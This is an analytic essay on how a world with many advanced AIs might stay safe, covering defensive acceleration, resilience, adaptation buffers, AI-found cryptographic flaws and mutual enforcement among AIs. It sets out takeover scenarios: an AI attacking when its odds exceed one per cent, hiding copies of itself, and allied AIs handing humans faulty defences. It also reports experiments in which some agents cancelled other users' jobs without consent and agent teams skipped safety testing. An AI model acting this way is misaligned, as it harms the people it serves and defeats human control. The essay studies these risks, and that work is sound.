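Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls this approach "d/acc", which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. *d/acc* (Buterin 2025) proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and choosing ones that do not give more power to a central authority. He thinks these two aims belong together because free societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest, which is roughly the dilemma that P1 to P5 describe.

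He imagines a possible pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, a software update lets people's pocket air testers recognise it. Filters already clean most indoor air. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out within two months. If the people who follow these rules infect nobody, they cut transmission by 60 per cent, which is enough to shrink the epidemic as long as filters have already brought it below 2.5 new infections per case. None of these measures requires finding out who made the virus or what computer they used.

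This would help greatly against the biological attacks that make P3 look strongest, but it may not be ready in time. Buterin says the best objection came from AI safety researchers, who told him that general AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. He replied with two proposals for slowing dangerous AI down. The first is to make people legally liable for harm, perhaps including the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week.

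Buterin leaves consumer hardware out of this pause to avoid putting spy chips in laptops. The pause would therefore delay projects that need data centres but would not stop anyone who could train general AI on gaming graphics cards, so it fits a world where P1 is not yet true.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want to strengthen defence, but they don't expect superintelligence to arrive soon and upend society. They recommend resilience, which is society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. Governments would fund early warning systems, protect whistleblowers, and help software developers adopt AI for defence. They think the alternative, non-proliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful AI, creates single points of failure. A flaw in one of a few widely used models could affect everyone who relies on it, as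 when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and a single leak could defeat a plan that assumes nobody else has the technology.

They apply this to cheap training in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They argue that a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could undo non-proliferation, and that it would do more damage if society had not prepared in other ways. They therefore treat P1, a premise in the case for a monopoly, as a reason to stop relying on control.

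Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite evidence comes from software. Programs that search for flaws automatically have been "superhuman" for years and are free to download. Attackers could use them, but so could defenders, who knew their own systems better, and the tools became a standard part of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful and that teenagers brought down major websites. It was survivable because people could repair the websites afterwards. Resilience is a weaker answer to an attack from which nobody recovers, and they do not propose it for that case. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero. They also concede that some of their recommendations, such as publishing models and encouraging competition, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

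Resilience is also politically difficult because it requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and power companies all to act, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by decree. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect this is why restrictions appeal to governments that are bad at ordinary policymaking. Resilience therefore depends on ordinary policymaking, which they say the American government does badly.

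### Using the time before everyone catches up

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should also reduce the harm a given capability does once it has spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier, meaning the best AI at any moment, and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. A government can keep track of the frontier because it stays expensive, but a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned enough soil.

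She calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They can stockpile masks, develop drugs that work against many viruses, teach power companies what to expect, and plan how to recover from a large cyberattack. Many of these measures do not need AI.

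Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying a model's publication, and forecasters can lengthen it by recognising a danger before anyone has built it. If a defence takes three years to install and a capability spreads one year after it appears, the warning has to come two years before the capability exists. At the rates of progress discussed earlier, small groups might be able to train a comparable model from scratch after three to nine years. But Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, because some developers publish their weights.

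The industry now talks in similar terms about hacking. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter called this interval "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). A few days later OpenAI said it would initially limit its Astra model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.

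Toner is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also acknowledges that somebody might find a trick that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. And she does not claim that the strategy would work against AI systems that try to take over.

### A danger that the leaders found first

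Two leading AI developers, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, announced on 5 December 2026 that each had independently found flaws, then unknown to the public, in some of the cryptography that secures the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had been there from the start. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

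Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so the company could publish both without endangering anybody. The December findings, however, concern cryptography that people rely on now.

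The remedy is to switch to post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. The US National Security Agency urged this switch on 2 December. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now.

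So far this is how an adaptation buffer should work, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Cryptographers had designed the new standards to resist future quantum computers powerful enough to break the old ones, and the standards happened to suit this threat too. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, had said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the switch to the new standards was already under way. There might be no comparable defence ready for a new virus.

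Unlike the government in Bostrom's story of easy nukes, the government could also tell people what to do without revealing dangerous details. Advice to replace a cipher reveals little about its flaw. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has said which standards are affected, or whether the flaws weaken or break them. This silence did some harm, as rumours spread that banks might be days or weeks from exposure.

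Nobody knows how long this buffer will last. Two companies separately found weaknesses within what they call "recent months", so a third could do the same, and they point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". The rest of the internet may take much longer to switch than these two companies. Switching also doesn't protect old messages that somebody has already recorded and could decrypt later.

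The case is encouraging about a world with a few leaders who answer to the same government. It is much weaker evidence about a world with ten thousand owners of general AI, any of whom could find such a flaw and keep it secret. Finding dangers first can also help a would-be monopolist as well as the public. A company that kept a serious enough flaw secret could use it to read its rivals' messages while they prepared to resist.

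### AIs that police one another

Once a buffer ends, the world needs a permanent way to live with many general AIs. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Tyre sketches a "lattice of agents" that all punish anyone who breaks a rule against destructive behaviour. Suppose ten AIs are about equally strong. If one attacks, the other nine join forces against it. Each can foresee this, so even an AI that cares nothing for the others has a reason to follow the rule and help enforce it.

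Tyre's conditions are that the strongest AI must not be much stronger than the second, or it could defeat the rest, and that the AIs must not collude. If strength adds up, six of the ten can overpower the other four and divide the world among themselves. Having most of the ten loyal to different people would not help if they were all copies of one model with the same hidden goal.

For the same reason, variety in design is valuable. A commenter under *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that having several leading AIs makes it more likely both that at least one is well aligned and that at least one is badly aligned. If five systems each had an independent even chance of being aligned, both probabilities would be about 97 per cent. The commenter adds that humans too weak to defeat either of two superintelligences might still decide which of them won a fight. But people would have to know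 which one to help. In a discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a critic of Buterin's optimism points out that if all the best AIs are allied, they could give humans defences that do not work.

The threat of punishment also has to outweigh the prize. If an AI values its place in a peaceful world at 1, ruling the world at 100 and defeat at 0, it should attack whenever its chance of winning is above 1 per cent. It might improve that chance by first hiding factories or copies of itself. Its dependence on human workers might restrain it for a while, but in *Foom & Doom 1* Byrnes argues that general AI will be able to survive without humans almost as soon as it exists, partly because there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies.

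The hardest condition to meet is that no cheap or easily hidden weapon gives a decisive edge to attackers or to the more intelligent side. Tyre thinks the lattice could work only if this condition holds, because threats do not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who would accept their own destruction, and some attacks would leave nobody to punish. So if P3 is true of biology, mutual enforcement is not enough on its own. People would first need the clean air and fast vaccines that Buterin wants to make a single attack survivable, and the AIs could then keep order.

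### How groups of AI agents behave now

Enforcement also has a free-rider problem, because each of the nine would prefer to leave the fighting to the other eight. Two 2026 experiments with language models, neither about war, give some idea of how serious it could be.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when each person has their own AI agent and the agents have to share something scarce. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings. In one, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, patients' agents competed for places in a fully booked clinic. The study compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that served everybody. The table gives the results for two of the models when agents could message one another, as percentages of the best possible outcome.

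| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue to merge software changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic appointments | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, which involved group meals and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

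The teams that shared a computing budget did worse as they grew, partly because a smaller share of the agents took part. When teams went from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5. That is about three active agents in a team of four for either model, and in a team of sixteen, four for GPT-5.6-sol and fewer than two for Sonnet 5. Quadrupling the number of AIs that could act as enforcers might therefore add very few that do.

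Some agents also broke unwritten rules. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. This is a problem for mutual enforcement, because an agent that cares about the total might see cancelling a job as good management, while the job's owner would see it as an attack.

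The remedies are more hopeful, because shared rules sometimes help separate agents more than a leader does. In the clinic, three written instructions raised Opus 5's teams from 71 to 95 per cent, well above the result with a coordinator. The instructions told each agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on what it heard from other callers and book before ending the call. In the software queue, Opus 5's agents did about as well with a shared list of priorities as with a leader.

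The comparison is also biased in favor of central control. The coordinator had no interests of its own and could not abuse its position, and nobody can guarantee that of a monopolist. And the agents were competing over budgets and appointments, not survival. The experiment did not test whether agents would punish a rival for breaking a rule, so the results show how hard coordination is but not whether deterrence would work.

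*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with no rivalry between them. Each task went either to one agent or to a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers with a shared goal. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experimenters wanted to see which requirement the agents would sacrifice.

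Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. With two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. Testing a model alone therefore doesn't show how a group of its copies will behave, and more capable models don't reliably have smaller gaps.

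Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each assume that somebody else will call an ambulance. Agents in a team were less likely than an agent working alone to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and fix it. When the experimenters accounted for these three behaviours, 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage disappeared. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most effective remedy was a written safety specification together with one agent responsible for overall safety and authorised to change anyone's work.

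The human operator of a team can appoint such an agent, but rival owners of general AI would have to agree on one, and an agent with authority over everyone's work starts to resemble a monopolist. The owners could instead agree in advance which group must respond to each kind of breach. The study suggests that assigning this responsibility would matter even if every AI were well-meaning. It cannot show whether AIs with conflicting goals would accept the arrangement, because all its agents were cooperative copies of Anthropic's models.

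### How sudden the jump would have to be

Byrnes argues that the dangerous AI will arrive too suddenly for any of these plans to work. In *Foom & Doom 1* he describes a far more powerful kind of AI emerging into an "utterly unprepared world". He expects that nobody will have used a weaker version of it first, even inside the company that builds it. There would be no small accidents to learn from, and no years in which many AIs of similar strength could get used to policing one another.

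This reply requires a faster jump against some defences than others. Air filters that are already installed work equally well whether the virus comes from a system that took ten years to develop or ten days. Byrnes thinks general AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, which is long enough to install a great many filters. His argument is therefore a reason to prepare before there is any warning. The remaining danger is that a superintelligence would choose an attack that nobody had prepared for.

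Defences that people begin only after a warning are more vulnerable. Byrnes is right about these if the jump and the leak of the method together take less time than installing the defence. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need up to about seven months after their announcement to replace their cryptography, with the replacement already designed. A two-year jump with visible signs at the start would leave enough time for that, but not for refitting most of the world's buildings. A jump of a few weeks would leave enough time for almost none of these defences.

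Mutual enforcement fails if the leader becomes stronger than all its rivals together before they catch up. Suppose N equally strong rivals are L months behind the leader, their strengths add up, and everyone's capability grows at the same exponential rate. The leader is then stronger than all of them together if capability doubles in less than L / log₂ N months.

| Number of rivals | Doubling time needed with a 3-month lead | Doubling time needed with a 12-month lead |
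|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| 16 | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| 64 | 2 weeks | 2 months |

If capability grows a millionfold in the two-year jump that Byrnes expects, it doubles about every 1.2 months. A group would then need a lead of nearly five months to beat sixteen rivals combined. If its method leaked after three months, it would be less than six times as strong as each rival, and they could still contain it if they noticed in time and acted together. His reply to mutual enforcement therefore holds if the first group can keep its secret for about half a year, or if the jump takes much less than two years. He allows for a faster jump, since his estimate of the research needed ranges from zero to 30 person-years.

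The calculation assumes that the rivals are building the same kind of AI. If only one group has it, that group faces a world defended by language models, and the outcome depends on how much those models have already secured. The cryptographic discoveries suggest that today's models can find more than the easy weaknesses Byrnes expects mediocre AI to find, since they found flaws in mathematics that experts had trusted. Each flaw that people repair leaves one fewer for a later system to exploit, so the jump in capability has to be larger.

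A slow jump would not remove the danger from people who want to kill. Somebody releasing a lethal virus doesn't need to be stronger than everyone else, and could succeed even if no AI was ever far ahead of the others. But a slow jump would give governments more time to clean the air, screen DNA orders and stockpile masks, and these measures matter more against a virus than the balance of power among AIs does.
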